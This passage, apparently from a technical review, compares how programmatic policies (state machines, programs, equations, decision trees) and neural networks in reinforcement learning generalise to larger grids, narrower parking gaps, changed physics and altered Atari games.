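| Training settings tried | 72, with the best chosen for each task | 216, with one chosen for all tasks |
| Seeds | 5, also used to choose the settings | 3 to choose the settings, then 30 |
| Training steps | 2 million | 2 million |
| Starting states | Random in every episode | Every placement in three tasks; five mazes with the goal in every position |

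Rajabpour and colleagues didn't change these differences one at a time, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any one. They also copied the 2021 scores instead of retraining the older policies. But some of the differences are less likely than others to explain the result.

Using more seeds makes the new result more precise but doesn't raise the average. The larger search over settings probably mattered little, because the learning rate, clipping and exploration values it selected were all among those Trivedi and colleagues tried. Four other settings also transferred perfectly in four tasks, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice. But only five of the 216 settings were good. The rest may have failed in training, where an engineer would notice, or only on the large grids, which would be more worrying.

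The starting states are also a weak explanation. Trivedi and colleagues drew a new starting state for every episode, and their networks had time to see many of them in two million steps. Their maze training was more varied than the re-run's, since the walls changed from episode to episode while the re-run used only five mazes. Yet on the mazes the recurrent network fell from 1.00 to 0.04, while the small network stayed at 1.00.

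This leaves the type of memory, the size of the network and differences in implementation as possible explanations. One of those differences, the step limit, could matter because Rajabpour and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 steps in the large maze, which helps a policy that finds its way slowly. I expect the type of memory to matter most, but I am guessing from the corridor example.

A network with a learned memory can learn behavior that depends on how long a small maze takes, but a network whose memory holds only one action has at most 80 different inputs after its first step (16 situations times five actions). Almost all of those inputs already occur on a small grid, so a large grid gives this network very few new ones, even though it is new to a policy that takes the whole grid as input.

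Two experiments would settle much of this. Retraining the recurrent network with the re-run's code and step limits would test the memory explanation. Giving the small network its coordinates as extra inputs, with everything else unchanged, would test the limited-view explanation.

### Evidence for hiding inputs

The 2021 study's own results on FourCorner offer some support for the limited view as the explanation for transfer. The program, the tree and the recurrent network received only the robot's surroundings as input, and all three kept their scores on the large grid. The fully convolutional network received the whole grid, and its score dropped from 0.20 to 0.00. But none of the four had learned the task well, and the scores varied widely between seeds.

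In another of Trivedi and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the limited view didn't protect the recurrent network, while the program held up fairly well. They kept the TopOff grid small but trained on only 5% of its 512 possible marker layouts, about 26, and then tested on all of them. LEAPS's return fell from 0.81 to 0.67. The recurrent network's return fell from 0.63 to 0.26. It lost about the same share as the convolutional network that saw the whole grid, which fell from 0.32 to 0.13.

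In the same test on Harvester, LEAPS dropped to 0.01 and the recurrent network stayed at 0.31, but this result is hard to interpret. Harvester has $2^{36}$ layouts, so even 5% of them is more than three billion, far more than any policy could see in training. Chance differences between the five seeds are a more likely cause than the layouts missing from training.

Evidence from outside Karel comes from control based on camera images. Rajabpour and colleagues cite work by Bertoin and colleagues (2022) and Grooten and colleagues (2024) on removing visual distractions that can hamper generalisation, and they regard their own results as consistent with that work. Grooten and colleagues' method learns what to mask, whereas the designers of Karel chose its tests by hand. A learned mask can remove a background that changes during training without affecting the reward. It would have more trouble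 with the corridor, where the coordinate predicts the right action perfectly in every training episode, so nothing in the reward favours masking it.

Hiding inputs can also remove information that a policy needs. On the small Harvester grid, the standard convolutional network that saw every cell scored 0.90, compared with 0.59 for the small network and 0.45 for LEAPS. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that several tasks are easier with the whole grid in view. A limited view suits the Maze task because the robot always has a wall beside it and can reach the goal by following the wall on its right. In wider corridors, following the wall can fail, and the robot needs to remember where it has been.

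## Repetition and memory: do loops and data structures give programs an advantage?

The small Karel networks solved 100×100 mazes with no memory beyond their last action, because a robot in a narrow maze always has a wall to follow. Programs should have more of an advantage on tasks that need more repetition or memory. A car in a tight parking space has to repeat a manoeuvre more times than it did in training, which a program can do with a loop. A robot in a maze with wide corridors may have to remember where it has been, which a program can do with a data structure such as a list or queue. A network has to learn an equivalent of these from experience.

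### How two modes get a car out of a tight space

Leaving out its start and end modes, the state machine that Inala and colleagues learned for parking is:

```
mode 1: velocity  2.4, steering  0.35
        if x ≤ -1.13:         go to mode 3
        if front gap ≤ 0.31:  go to mode 2
mode 2: velocity -2.0, steering -0.09
        if rear gap ≤ 0.33:   go to mode 1
mode 3: velocity  1.6, steering -0.35
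        if heading ≤ 1.58:    stop
```

Here $x$ is the car's sideways position, and a heading of about 1.57 radians (90 degrees) is parallel to the lane. In general, each mode $m$ has an action function, which turns the observation $o$ into an action, and a switching condition $G_m^{m'}$ for each mode $m'$ the machine can move to from $m$. The machine moves to the mode with the largest value of $G_m^{m'}(o)$ if that value is at least 0, and otherwise stays in $m$. For parking, the designers allowed only constant actions and conditions that compare one variable with a threshold.

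The policy needs the modes because a car halfway between its neighbours could be driving forward or backward, and its position is the same in both cases. One bit of memory is enough to distinguish them.

A rough calculation shows why the same loop works in a narrower gap. In the standard bicycle model of a car, driving one metre with steering angle $\psi$ and wheelbase $\ell$ turns the car by $\tan(\psi)/\ell$ radians. Mode 1 therefore turns it to the left by $0.365/\ell$ per metre. Mode 2 steers the other way but also drives backward, so the car keeps turning left, by $0.090/\ell$ per metre. If the car can travel $s$ metres between the two thresholds, one pass forward and back turns it by about

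$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{(0.365 + 0.090)\, s}{\ell}.$$

If the wheelbase is, say, 3 metres, each pass turns the car by about 9 degrees when $s$ is 1 metre and about 4 degrees when $s$ is half a metre. Halving the room doubles the number of passes, but the program doesn't store that number, so it doesn't have to change.

The loop still needs more than 0.64 of spare room, because its thresholds keep 0.31 free at one end and 0.33 at the other. Inala and colleagues show that a user can edit these numbers by hand. They raised the steering angle in mode 1 to its maximum of 0.5 and then lowered both thresholds to 0.1, which reduces the reserved room to 0.2. They point out that there is no straightforward way to make such a change to a neural network.

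### Adaptive teaching

State machines are hard to learn because a small change to a threshold can send the car into a different sequence of modes. Making the switches probabilistic makes the effect of such changes more gradual, but the search still gets stuck in poor solutions. Adaptive teaching divides the work between a student, which is the state machine, and a teacher, which computes a separate plan for each starting position.

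1. Draw several starting positions. For each one, the teacher computes a plan without loops, such as "forward and left for 0.9 seconds, backward and right for 0.7 seconds". The steering angles and durations are continuous numbers and the method has a model of the car's dynamics, so the teacher can improve them by following gradients.
2. The student works out which of its modes each segment of a plan probably belongs to. In one published example, a segment had a 65% probability of belonging to one mode and 35% of belonging to another.
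3. The student sets each mode's action to the weighted average of the actions in its segments. It then looks for switching conditions that would end each segment at about the right moment, starting from a trivial condition and adding one comparison at a time.
4. The teacher plans again, this time preferring plans that the student could have produced.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. The eight tasks took between 2 and 13 rounds.

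In step 4, the teacher's plan $\tau_k$ for starting position $x_k$ maximises

$$\lambda R(\tau_k) + \log p(\tau_k \mid \pi, x_k),$$

where $R$ is the reward, $p$ is the probability that the current student $\pi$ would follow this plan, and $\lambda = 100$ sets the balance. The second term is needed because the best plan for a wide space may be a single sweep, while the best plan for a narrow one may be an irregular series of moves, and one small state machine can't imitate both. The teacher looks for plans that share a pattern. In an example with two starting positions, its plans had the best possible reward of 0 in both rounds, while the student's rewards rose from −0.30 and −0.36 to −0.15 and −0.04.

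The method had access to a model of the dynamics, which the neural policies lacked. Inala and colleagues reply that the networks already performed almost perfectly in training on most tasks, so a model could have improved little there. That answers the concern about training scores, but the teacher's plans also have a regular pattern that reinforcement learning doesn't encourage. Training a recurrent network to imitate the same plans would show whether this pattern or the state machine was responsible for transfer, but the study didn't do this.

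### Eight tasks, four of them easy for networks

Inala and colleagues compared their state machines with feed-forward and recurrent networks trained by PPO, and with state machines optimised directly by numerical methods. They ran each method five times and kept the policy that did best in training. For the first six tasks below, they tested each policy on 1,000 runs and counted a run as a success if the system stayed safe and reached its goal. For the last two, they measured the remaining distance from the goal, so lower is better.

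| Task | Training → test | Modes | State machine in the test | Feed-forward network in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | Gap of 12–13.5 m → 11–12 m | 3 | Perfect | Poor |
| Quadcopter | Obstacle course of 40 m → 80 m | 2 | Some late collisions | Poor |
| Quadcopter, obstacles hidden | Course of 60 m → 120 m | 2 | Some late collisions | Poor, as in training |
| Cart-pole | 5 s, pole length 0.5 → 300 s, pole length 1.0 | 2 | Perfect | Poor |
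| Pendulum | Mass of 1–1.5 kg → 1.5–5 kg | 2 | Perfect | Good, but slower |
| Swimmer | Segment length 1 → 0.75 | 4 | Perfect | Good, but slower |
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | Link masses of 0.2–0.5 → 0.5–2 | 2 | Error 0.02 | Error 0.00 |
| Mountain car | Engine power of 5–15 → 3–5 (×10⁻⁴) | 2 | Error 0.008 | Error 0.000 |

The recurrent networks often failed even in training, and they transferred less well than the feed-forward ones. Memory is therefore not much use to a network unless the network can be trained to use it.

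The feed-forward networks transferred on four of the eight tasks, and some of those also involve repetition. A mountain car with a weaker engine has to rock back and forth more often, but the network still reached the top sooner than the state machine in both training and test. It can repeat the motion as often as necessary without memory, because it only has to push in the direction the car is already moving, which the velocity shows at every moment. The learned pendulum policy follows the same kind of rule. Repetition should only favour state machines when the current observation doesn't show which phase of the cycle the system is in.

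Of the four tasks on which the networks failed, parking fits this description best. Cart-pole does not fit, because a simple equation of the current state can balance the pole indefinitely. The networks trained on five-second episodes, and a policy can keep the pole up for that long while the cart slowly drifts. A 300-second test would expose the drift. In the first quadcopter task, the observations include the distance travelled. A network could tie its manoeuvres to particular distances, as the robot in the corridor tied its turn to cell 7, and fail beyond 40 metres. The state machine had the same inputs, but its accelerations depend only on the vertical speed. Training the cart-pole networks on longer episodes and hiding the distance from the quadcopter networks would test these explanations, but the 2025 re-runs covered only parking.

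The mountain-car results also show that a small state machine can succeed in training and still fail in the test. The directly optimised state machine had an error of 0.006 in training but 2.18 in the test, compared with a test error of 0.008 for the one trained by adaptive teaching. The two belonged to nearly the same class of policies, although the directly optimised machine's switching conditions could mix several variables. At least on this task, the state-machine form did not guarantee transfer, and adaptive teaching seems to have helped.

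More varied training did not fix the parking networks either. In a separate experiment, Inala and colleagues kept the test gaps between 11 and 12 metres and extended the training range downward in steps, from a fixed gap of 13 metres to the full range from 11 to 13. The network's test performance rose at first, then fell as the network became unable to learn the training task. The widest training range included every test gap, so the network's failures after training on it were not due to extrapolation. The state machine transferred well from most of the training ranges.

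### The parking re-run

Rajabpour and colleagues repeated the parking experiment with more seeds, and the state machines did much worse than in 2020. Their neural policy was a deep Q-network (DQN) with one hidden layer of 64 units. A DQN estimates the future return of each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. It did better than PPO or DDPG in preliminary tests. They tested every seed on 100 starting positions from the training range and 100 from the narrower test range.

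| Measure | State machines (30 seeds) | DQN (15 seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| Training starts solved | 26% | 86% |
| Test starts solved | 16% | 18% |
| Generalisation gap | 10 points | 68 points |
| Seeds that solve all 100 training starts | 2 | 6 |
| Seeds that solve all 100 test starts | 2 | 0 |

The networks have slightly higher average test success. The state machines have a much smaller generalisation gap, but mainly because they learned so little. Two of the 30 state-machine seeds were fully successful, against none of the 15 network seeds. This is weak evidence for the state machines, because both successes would fall among them 44% of the time even if the two methods were equally likely to produce such a seed.

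Programs compare best with networks when only the seeds that solved every training start are counted. Two state machines and six of the 15 networks met that standard. Both state machines also solved every test start, and none of the six networks did. If the two methods transferred equally well, this split would have a probability of about 4%. The six networks solved at most 45% of their test starts on average, a limit that assumes they produced every successful test run among the 15 networks.

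But the two perfect state machines aren't typical of the method. Together, the 30 state machines solved roughly 480 test starts, and these two account for 200 of them. The other 28 averaged about 21 successes out of 100 in training and 10 in the test, so using a state machine doesn't ensure transfer if the loop it has learned is poor.

An engineer could still find the state machines more useful. If one run in 15 produces a perfect policy, 44 runs give a 95% chance of at least one, and the engineer can identify it from the training results.

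Selecting the best run explains part of the difference from 2020. In the re-run, two of 30 state machines solved all 100 training starts. At that rate, the best of five would do so 29% of the time. The true rate could be as high as 22%, which would raise that chance to 71%. The 2020 result may have been partly luck, or the two implementations may differ. For the networks, the same calculation gives a 92% chance that the best of five solves every training start, which matches the earlier finding that networks learn the task and then fail on narrower gaps.

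The re-run may also have put the networks at a disadvantage. Rajabpour and colleagues describe adding the last action to the network's inputs for Karel and the wide mazes but not for parking, where it could have served the same purpose as the state machine's mode. They also limited the network to three, five or seven evenly spaced values for each control, whereas the state machine could choose any velocity and steering angle. To test on parking the remedy that worked on Karel's grids, a network could be given its last action and only the few measurements that the state machine uses.

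The 2026 version, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, makes a stronger claim for networks. However, its abstract gives no new parking figures, and the project page shows results for racing and Karel but not parking. Unless new parking runs support that claim, the better conclusion is the preprint's more cautious one, that programs have a slight edge but neither kind of policy is reliable.

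### Longer tasks from reusable programs

A loop can make a program much shorter than the behaviour it produces. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* bounds the size of an optimal grid-world program by a polynomial in the number of regions of the grid, so the bound doesn't rise when a grid grows without gaining regions. The proof doesn't show how to learn such programs, and the failure of LEAPS on Harvester shows that learning them is difficult.

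Lin, Lee and colleagues report in *Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework* that policies from earlier programmatic methods struggle with long, repetitive tasks and fail to generalise to even longer ones. Loops should let programs handle such tasks, and the criticism comes from researchers who favour programs. Their method, HIPO, uses short programs as reusable skills, called options, and a neural network chooses which one to run next. If one program clears a row and another moves the robot to the next row, the network can alternate between them for as long as the task lasts.

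Like HIPO, Program Machine Policies (POMP) use a symbolic part to carry out skills and a learned component to organise them. In POMP, whole programs are the modes of a state machine, and a learned function switches between them. In the parking policy, by contrast, each mode was a constant action and the symbolic part decided when to switch.

A network that chooses among ready-made skills makes far fewer decisions on a long task than one that chooses every step. It would have this advantage whether the skills were programs or small neural networks, so success on longer tasks would not be evidence specifically for programs. Comparing equally good skills of both kinds under the same high-level policy would show how much the programs themselves contribute.

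### A program that has the map

Rajabpour and colleagues designed SparseMaze to show where programs should have a clear advantage. The robot Karel earns a reward of 1 for reaching a marker in a maze whose corridors are two cells wide. The policies are trained on 20×20 grids and tested on 100×100 grids. The researchers argue that a robot without a wall to guide it has to remember the cells it has visited, which a program can do with a stack (which returns the newest item first) or a queue (which returns the oldest first).

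For the programs, they used FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the search keeps the versions that score well. The language model was Qwen 2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters. After 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm for finding shortest paths:

```
put the starting cell in a queue
repeat until the marker is found:
    take the oldest cell out of the queue
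    add its open, unvisited neighbours to the queue,
        each with the path that leads to it
```

The neural policy was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network with a learned memory, trained by PPO for five million steps.

| Policy | Return on 20×20 | Return on 100×100 |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch program (one run) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recurrent network (30 seeds) | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The network's return didn't fall when the maze grew, but it had never learned the small maze, so this experiment doesn't show whether a neural solution would transfer. The sparse reward makes the task hard to learn because the network gets no signal until it happens to reach the marker. The environment description that the researchers gave the language model also mentions a dense reward for getting closer to the marker. Training the network with that reward first could show whether it fails for lack of memory or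 lack of feedback.

The program and the network probably also had quite different information. The program reads the position of every wall, the robot's position and direction, and the marker's location. The language model's prompt included instructions for accessing all of this information. The program plans the whole route before the robot moves.

The preprint doesn't list all of the network's inputs. It introduces the problem with a robot that senses only the cells around it, and it says the network also received its previous action. The prompt describes an observation with four yes-or-no values: whether the cells ahead, to the left and to the right are clear, and whether a marker is present. Most likely, the network received those four values and its last action. If so, it had to explore an unknown maze, whereas the program planned a route on a complete map.

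Rajabpour and colleagues had found the opposite imbalance in earlier work, where networks received more inputs than programs did. They call the experiment a proof of concept and acknowledge that breadth-first search assumes the agent can "jump around" between distant cells, which a robot that has to travel from cell to cell can't do.

The program's perfect score also comes from a single run tested on ten starting states. More runs would show how reliably FunSearch finds the algorithm, but testing a correct version on more mazes would add little, because breadth-first search works on any finite map. A larger problem for the comparison is that a language model trained on code will have been trained on many examples of breadth-first search, while the network started from random weights. The result shows that a program can express a general solution and that a language model can supply it, but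 not that a search guided by reward would discover how to use a queue.

### Does the wide maze need a queue?

Breadth-first search finds the shortest path, but the reward for reaching the marker is 1 regardless of path length, so a slower strategy could earn the same return if the step limit allowed it.

Following a wall may be such a strategy, even in SparseMaze. According to the prompt, the environment carves each maze by depth-first search, which normally produces a maze without loops. In a corridor two cells wide, every cell lies along a wall or at a corner. A robot that keeps a wall on its right from the start will go up one side of each corridor and down the other, and in a maze without loops it will eventually visit every cell. It would need no queue and hardly any memory. The strategy can fail if the maze contains loops or the robot starts with no wall on its right, because the robot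 may then circle forever.

Rajabpour and colleagues list the best training settings for a network whose only memory is its last action, the type that solved the narrow mazes, but they report no SparseMaze score for it. That score, along with one for a hand-written wall follower, would show whether SparseMaze requires more memory than the original mazes. Scoring policies by path length, or adding loops and open areas, would make SparseMaze a better test of data structures.

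A maze that does require a record of visited cells would put a network with a fixed-size memory at a disadvantage. At one bit per cell, the record needs 400 bits for a 20×20 grid and 10,000 bits for a 100×100 grid. The GRU's memory consisted of 64 numbers, or 2,048 bits at 32 bits each, and a network can't use all of those bits reliably. It could in principle hold the record for the smaller grid but not the larger one.

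### Networks with more memory

Rajabpour and colleagues note that recurrent networks can in theory compute anything a computer can, but are more limited in practice. The theoretical result requires numbers of unlimited precision. With limited precision, a recurrent network has a finite number of internal states, so it is itself a very large state machine. This limit doesn't matter for parking, which needs only one bit of memory regardless of the number of repetitions.

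The type of recurrent network can matter when a task involves counting. Rajabpour and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, which found that long short-term memory (LSTM) networks can easily learn to count with finite-precision numbers, while GRUs are strictly weaker. The SparseMaze experiment used a GRU. An LSTM might not have solved the maze either, and the LSTM policies in the 2020 benchmarks did poorly, but one GRU result isn't enough to judge all networks with memory.

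Designers can also attach a data structure to a network. Rajabpour and colleagues cite Joulin and Mikolov (2015) for the difficulty that neural models have with stacks, but that paper also offers a remedy. It gives a recurrent network a stack, and the network learns when to add and remove items. This network learned simple sequence patterns that standard recurrent networks could not. Inala and colleagues mention networks that use recursion to manipulate lists longer than those in training, but they say it isn't obvious how to apply such architectures to control, where the learner has no worked examples of each step. Neither the parking re-run nor SparseMaze included a network of this kind.

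If the network could see the map, as the program could, it wouldn't need an explicit queue either. Let $D_k(c)$ be the estimated distance from cell $c$ to the marker after $k$ rounds, starting at 0 for the marker's cell and infinity everywhere else. Each round updates every open cell from its open neighbours $N(c)$:

$$D_{k+1}(c) = \min\Big(D_k(c),\; 1 + \min_{c' \in N(c)} D_k(c')\Big).$$

After $k$ rounds, the distances are correct for every cell within $k$ steps of the marker, and the robot can follow decreasing distances to reach it. The update is local and the same for every cell, so a small convolutional network applied repeatedly can approximate it. Unlike a network with a fixed number of layers, one that repeats the same layer until the distances stop changing can handle a maze of any size. The designer has again supplied the key idea, here by building the repetition into the architecture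 instead of a program. This does not establish whether reinforcement learning would find the right weights.

More training may not be enough for ordinary networks. The language models that Tong and colleagues tested on shortest-path problems handled new maps but failed on longer problems. SparseMaze changes the map and the length at once, so if a network learned the 20×20 mazes and then failed at 100×100, it would be unclear which change caused the failure. Testing the network first on new 20×20 mazes, and then on larger mazes sorted by the distance to the marker, would separate the effects of the two changes.

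## Trees, equations and object-based agents when physics or game rules change

Researchers have trained equations, decision trees and object-based agents on pendulums, walking robots, a chemical reactor and Atari games, but many of the published scores come from the same environments in which the policies trained. For example, *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* uses a recurrent network to generate short equations. The equations outperformed seven deep reinforcement learning algorithms, by average rank, on eight benchmark tasks. This shows that an equation can be good enough for such tasks, but it doesn't test transfer.

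The ranking also depends on who runs the comparison. In *Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues compared the same method's published scores with those of seven well-tuned neural algorithms, three of which ranked higher. Their own method, ESPL, came third, behind two neural algorithms. These scores also come from the training environments, with new random starting states.

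ESPL starts from a network whose units compute sines, exponentials, logarithms, products and quotients. Each connection has a probability of staying in the network, and training lowers these probabilities until few connections remain. What is left is short enough to write out as an equation. For the cart-pole it was

$$a = 17.17\,\theta + 1.2\,\omega,$$

where $\theta$ is the pole's angle and $\omega$ its angular velocity. The equation earned the maximum score of 1,000.

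### A cart-pole equation with a longer pole or a heavier cart

A little physics predicts how this equation will transfer, without any test runs. Suppose the pole has all its weight at the tip and is light compared with the cart. Let $M$ be the mass of the cart, $l$ the length of the pole and $F$ the force on the cart. For small tilts,

$$l\,\ddot\theta = g\,\theta - \frac{F}{M}.$$

Gravity makes the pole fall further, and pushing the cart towards the side where the pole leans brings it back. The simulator multiplies the policy's action by a force scale $f$, so $F = f a$. With $f = 10$ newtons and $M = 1$ kg as example values, the equation gives

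$$l\,\ddot\theta = 9.8\,\theta - 171.7\,\theta - 12\,\omega = -161.9\,\theta - 12\,\omega.$$

The length appears only on the left side of the equation, so in this model the pole returns to upright however long it is. A longer pole reacts more slowly and swings further past upright before settling. A heavier cart weakens the correction, because $M$ divides both terms that come from the policy. Above about 17.5 kg, $171.7/M$ is less than 9.8, so the correction is too weak to overcome gravity and the pole falls.

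| Cart | Pole | First swing past upright, as a share of the starting tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 0.5 m | 6% |
| 1 kg | 1 m | 19% |
| 1 kg | 2 m | 33% |
| 5 kg | 1 m | 46% |
| 20 kg | 1 m | The pole falls |

The equation tolerates large changes because it reacts to the current error, not because it is symbolic. A neural policy whose output has the same two slopes near the upright position would behave identically for small tilts. If the motor has a maximum force, both policies would also fail from the same large tilts.

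Reading the formula also exposes a weakness that can't be seen from the perfect training score. The formula leaves out the cart's position and velocity, which are included in the equation that Hein and colleagues found for the same task. Once the pole is upright, the force is zero and the cart keeps rolling at whatever speed it has. In the simplified model, a 1 kg cart that starts at rest with the pole tilted by 0.05 radians ends up moving at about 0.036 metres per second. It travels 0.7 metres in 20 seconds but 11 metres in 300 seconds, so on a track of a few metres it would fail a test as long as the one that Inala and colleagues used.

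### Equations for unseen tasks

Guo and colleagues also tested equations on tasks not used in training. Their extension of ESPL produces a new equation for each task. The agent first spends a few episodes in the new task, and an encoder network summarises them as context variables. Two more networks use those variables to set the equation's constants and select which connections to keep. No weights change, but the agent does get data from the test environment, which Kirk and colleagues' definition of zero-shot transfer rules out.

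The two neural baselines received the same kind of experience. PEARL gives the state and the context variables to an ordinary policy network, while Hyper uses one network to generate the weights of another. Four of the six tasks varied the physical parameters of a hopper, a walker, a lunar lander and a double pendulum. The other two, a cart-pole with different forces and pole lengths and a half-cheetah with different target speeds, had test values outside the training distribution.

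Guo and colleagues report the results as learning curves averaged over five runs. The equations matched or beat the baselines on all six tasks. On the half-cheetah, both neural baselines' test returns fell as training went on, which Guo and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The equations' returns fell less. On the cart-pole, the equations reached the best return sooner.

This comparison is fairer than most of the race-track and grid comparisons, because all three policies used the same training framework and the same type of critic, the network that estimates future return. It gives some support to the idea that a restricted class of policies overfits less. But ESPL's "symbolic network" is a neural network with unusual units, and training penalises every connection it keeps. The baselines had different units and, judging by the description, no such penalty. Training an ordinary network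 with the same penalty would show whether the symbolic operations matter or only the small number of connections.

The cart-pole equations also show that the task needs little adaptation. They all had the form $a = c_1\theta + c_2\omega$ plus a small constant. When Guo and colleagues varied the force scale between 8 and 12 and the pole length between 0.3 and 0.7, $c_1$ stayed roughly between 20 and 26 and $c_2$ between 1.4 and 1.8, with both rising for weaker forces and longer poles. In the simplified model, any fixed pair of values from these ranges would keep the pole up in all of those settings.

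### Equations with memory

The cart-pole equation reacts only to the present state. de Vries, Keemink and van Gerven (2024), in *Discovering Dynamic Symbolic Policies with Genetic Programming*, evolved equations that also have two memory variables. One of their tasks is to push a mass on a spring to a target position $x^*$:

$$\ddot x = -k\,x - d\,\dot x + u.$$

Here $u$ is the policy's force, $k$ the stiffness of the spring and $d$ the friction. Stiffness varied between 0 and 2 from trial to trial and friction between 0 and 1.5, and the policy could observe neither. The best equation without memory was

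$$u = -1.10\,x - 0.73\,\dot x + 1.83\,x^* + 0.17.$$

The mass comes to rest where its velocity and acceleration are both zero, at $x = (1.83\,x^* + 0.17)/(k + 1.10)$. For a target of 2, it stops at 2.39 if $k = 0.5$, at 1.82 if $k = 1$ and at 1.47 if $k = 1.5$. No choice of constants in an equation of this form can be right for every spring.

The best equation with memory was

$$\dot m_1 = 27.76\,(x + \dot x - x^* - m_1), \qquad \dot m_2 = 0.32\,m_1, \qquad u = x^* - m_1^3 - m_2.$$

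The evolved formula contains the equivalent of a PID controller's integral term. The variable $m_2$ changes until $m_1$ is zero, and when the mass is at rest, $m_1$ settles at zero only if $x = x^*$. So if the mass comes to rest, it rests on the target, whatever the stiffness. With very little friction, it can keep oscillating around the target instead.

Memory helped the neural baseline too. De Vries and colleagues trained this small network, which had five memory variables, with an evolutionary method that used the same population size and number of generations as for the equations. In all 20 runs on the varying spring, it came close to an optimal controller computed separately for each spring. Many of the evolved equations with memory did better than any without it, and a few matched the network, but some did worse than every memoryless equation.

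The result was different for a chemical reactor in which the policy controls the flow of coolant. Eight physical parameters vary between trials. The network scored lower on average than the equations, and several equations with memory scored highest. De Vries and colleagues suggest that five neurons could not easily approximate the nonlinear response that the reactor needs. The scale of the inputs may also have hurt the network. Temperatures range from about 200 to 600, and tanh units give nearly the same output for all inputs that large unless they are rescaled. The paper describes adding logarithms and exponentials to help the equations handle these values, but it does not describe rescaling them for the network.

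The best equation with memory beat the best network in three of the seven experiments. Both kinds of policy were trained on varying parameters and validated on new values from the same ranges. The study therefore tests interpolation, and neither kind had a general advantage at it.

### How SYMPOL trains a tree

Most methods for training trees on control tasks first train a network and then distil it into a tree. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2025) train the tree itself with PPO, the algorithm behind many of the neural policies in earlier sections. PPO needs gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would affect the policy. A tree doesn't naturally have them, because a small change to a threshold usually leaves every decision unchanged and occasionally reverses one.

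Their method, SYMPOL, writes each split as a formula:

$$S(s) = \mathrm{round}\big(\sigma(s_i - \tau)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the state variable $s_i$ is above the threshold $\tau$, the result is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Multiplying the results along a path (with $1 - S$ for every "no" branch) gives 1 for exactly one leaf, and that leaf supplies the action. Training then repeats four steps:

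1. Run the tree in the environment and record what happens.
2. Use a separate neural network, the critic, to estimate how much better or worse each action turned out than expected.
3. Compute the gradient as if the rounding were not there, using the slope of $\sigma$. The slope is 0.25 when $s_i$ equals the threshold and about 0.02 when it is four units away, so the states closest to a threshold have the most influence on where it moves. A similar trick lets the gradient change which variable a split uses.
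4. Update the leaves, thresholds and choices of variable so that actions that turned out well become more likely.

A change near the top of the tree can send many states down a different branch, which makes training unstable. SYMPOL therefore gradually increases the experience it collects between updates, up to 128 times the initial amount. The critic isn't needed after training. Removing redundant branches reduced the trees from a maximum of 255 nodes to about 50 on average.

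Marton and colleagues' score tables cover only the environments in which the policies trained, so any evidence about transfer comes from a separate case study. In the tables, the trees matched a standard network on the cart-pole task but scored far lower on the lunar lander task (−57 against 241). They did about as well as the network on small grid worlds, and better on one with a gap in a wall of lava (0.953 against 0.760).

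### A readable failure

The case study uses DistShift, a small grid world in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. The tree maps the 3×3 block of cells in the agent's view to an action, and it solved the task consistently.

When Marton and colleagues read the tree, they found that it had not learned to look for the goal. In essence it had two rules:

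```
keep an empty cell on your left (in effect, follow the wall)
do not step into lava
```

In the training layout, following the wall happens to lead to the goal. The tree contains no rule for getting around lava, so the researchers predicted that it would fail in other layouts. When they placed the goal and the lava at random, the agent got stuck, and the neural policies failed in the same way.

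This tree was symbolic, compact and limited to a small view, but it didn't transfer. The small Karel networks also had a limited view, but they had trained from many starting positions. In DistShift's single training layout, a wall-following rule and a goal-seeking rule scored equally well, and nothing about a tree's structure makes the goal-seeking rule more likely to be learned.

Marton and colleagues then retrained the tree with the goal and lava in random positions, a form of the domain randomisation that robotics researchers use for networks. The new tree identifies the goal, steers the agent into it and avoids lava and walls, and it is still small enough to read. The case study shows the agent's paths on a randomised layout but gives no success rates. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) illustrates the tree before and after retraining on two such layouts.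 These examples show that retraining can work, but not how often it does.

More varied training fixed the fault, and it could be used just as well for a network. The tree's form helped in finding the fault, because a reader can notice that no rule mentions the goal. To find the same fault in a network, someone has to think of moving the goal and then run the test.

Being able to read trees can be valuable even if they transfer no better than networks. An engineer who can't test the new environments could read the trees and discard the faulty ones, but couldn't tell apart networks that all have perfect training scores.

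It is less clear how reliably people can do this. Marton and colleagues knew what to look for because DistShift was designed to test for this kind of mistake, and their case study doesn't measure how well other readers would do. The policy also has to stay small. Guo and colleagues use three symbols in their equations for the cart-pole, but an average of about 25 for each of a hopping robot's three joints, and they acknowledge that such policies become harder to interpret.

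The reader must also be looking at the policy that will run. On a pendulum task, a network scored −191, while a depth-five tree distilled from such a network scored −1,251. Someone reading that tree would learn little about how the network behaves. SYMPOL avoids this problem because the tree it trains is itself the policy.

### Atari games with altered rules

Atari games allow a broader test, because researchers can change one rule and keep everything else the same. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) modifies the games through the console's memory because their source code isn't public. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them to zero turns every car black. Other changes stop the cars, rearrange the maze in Ms. Pac-Man or remove the monkeys that attack the player in Kangaroo.

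The best-known change is to Pong. In the original game, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's height is almost as good a guide as the ball itself. HackAtari's "lazy enemy" variant makes the opponent stand still after returning the ball, which should barely affect an agent that tracks the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues trained networks with PPO on the last four screen images and averaged their scores over three seeds. They also tested at least three people per game. Only the PPO agents in the third column had trained on the altered game.

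| Game and change | PPO: original → altered | PPO trained on the altered game | People: original → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 16.0 → −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 → −12.2 |
| Freeway, black cars | 31.4 → 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 → 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 2,312 → 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
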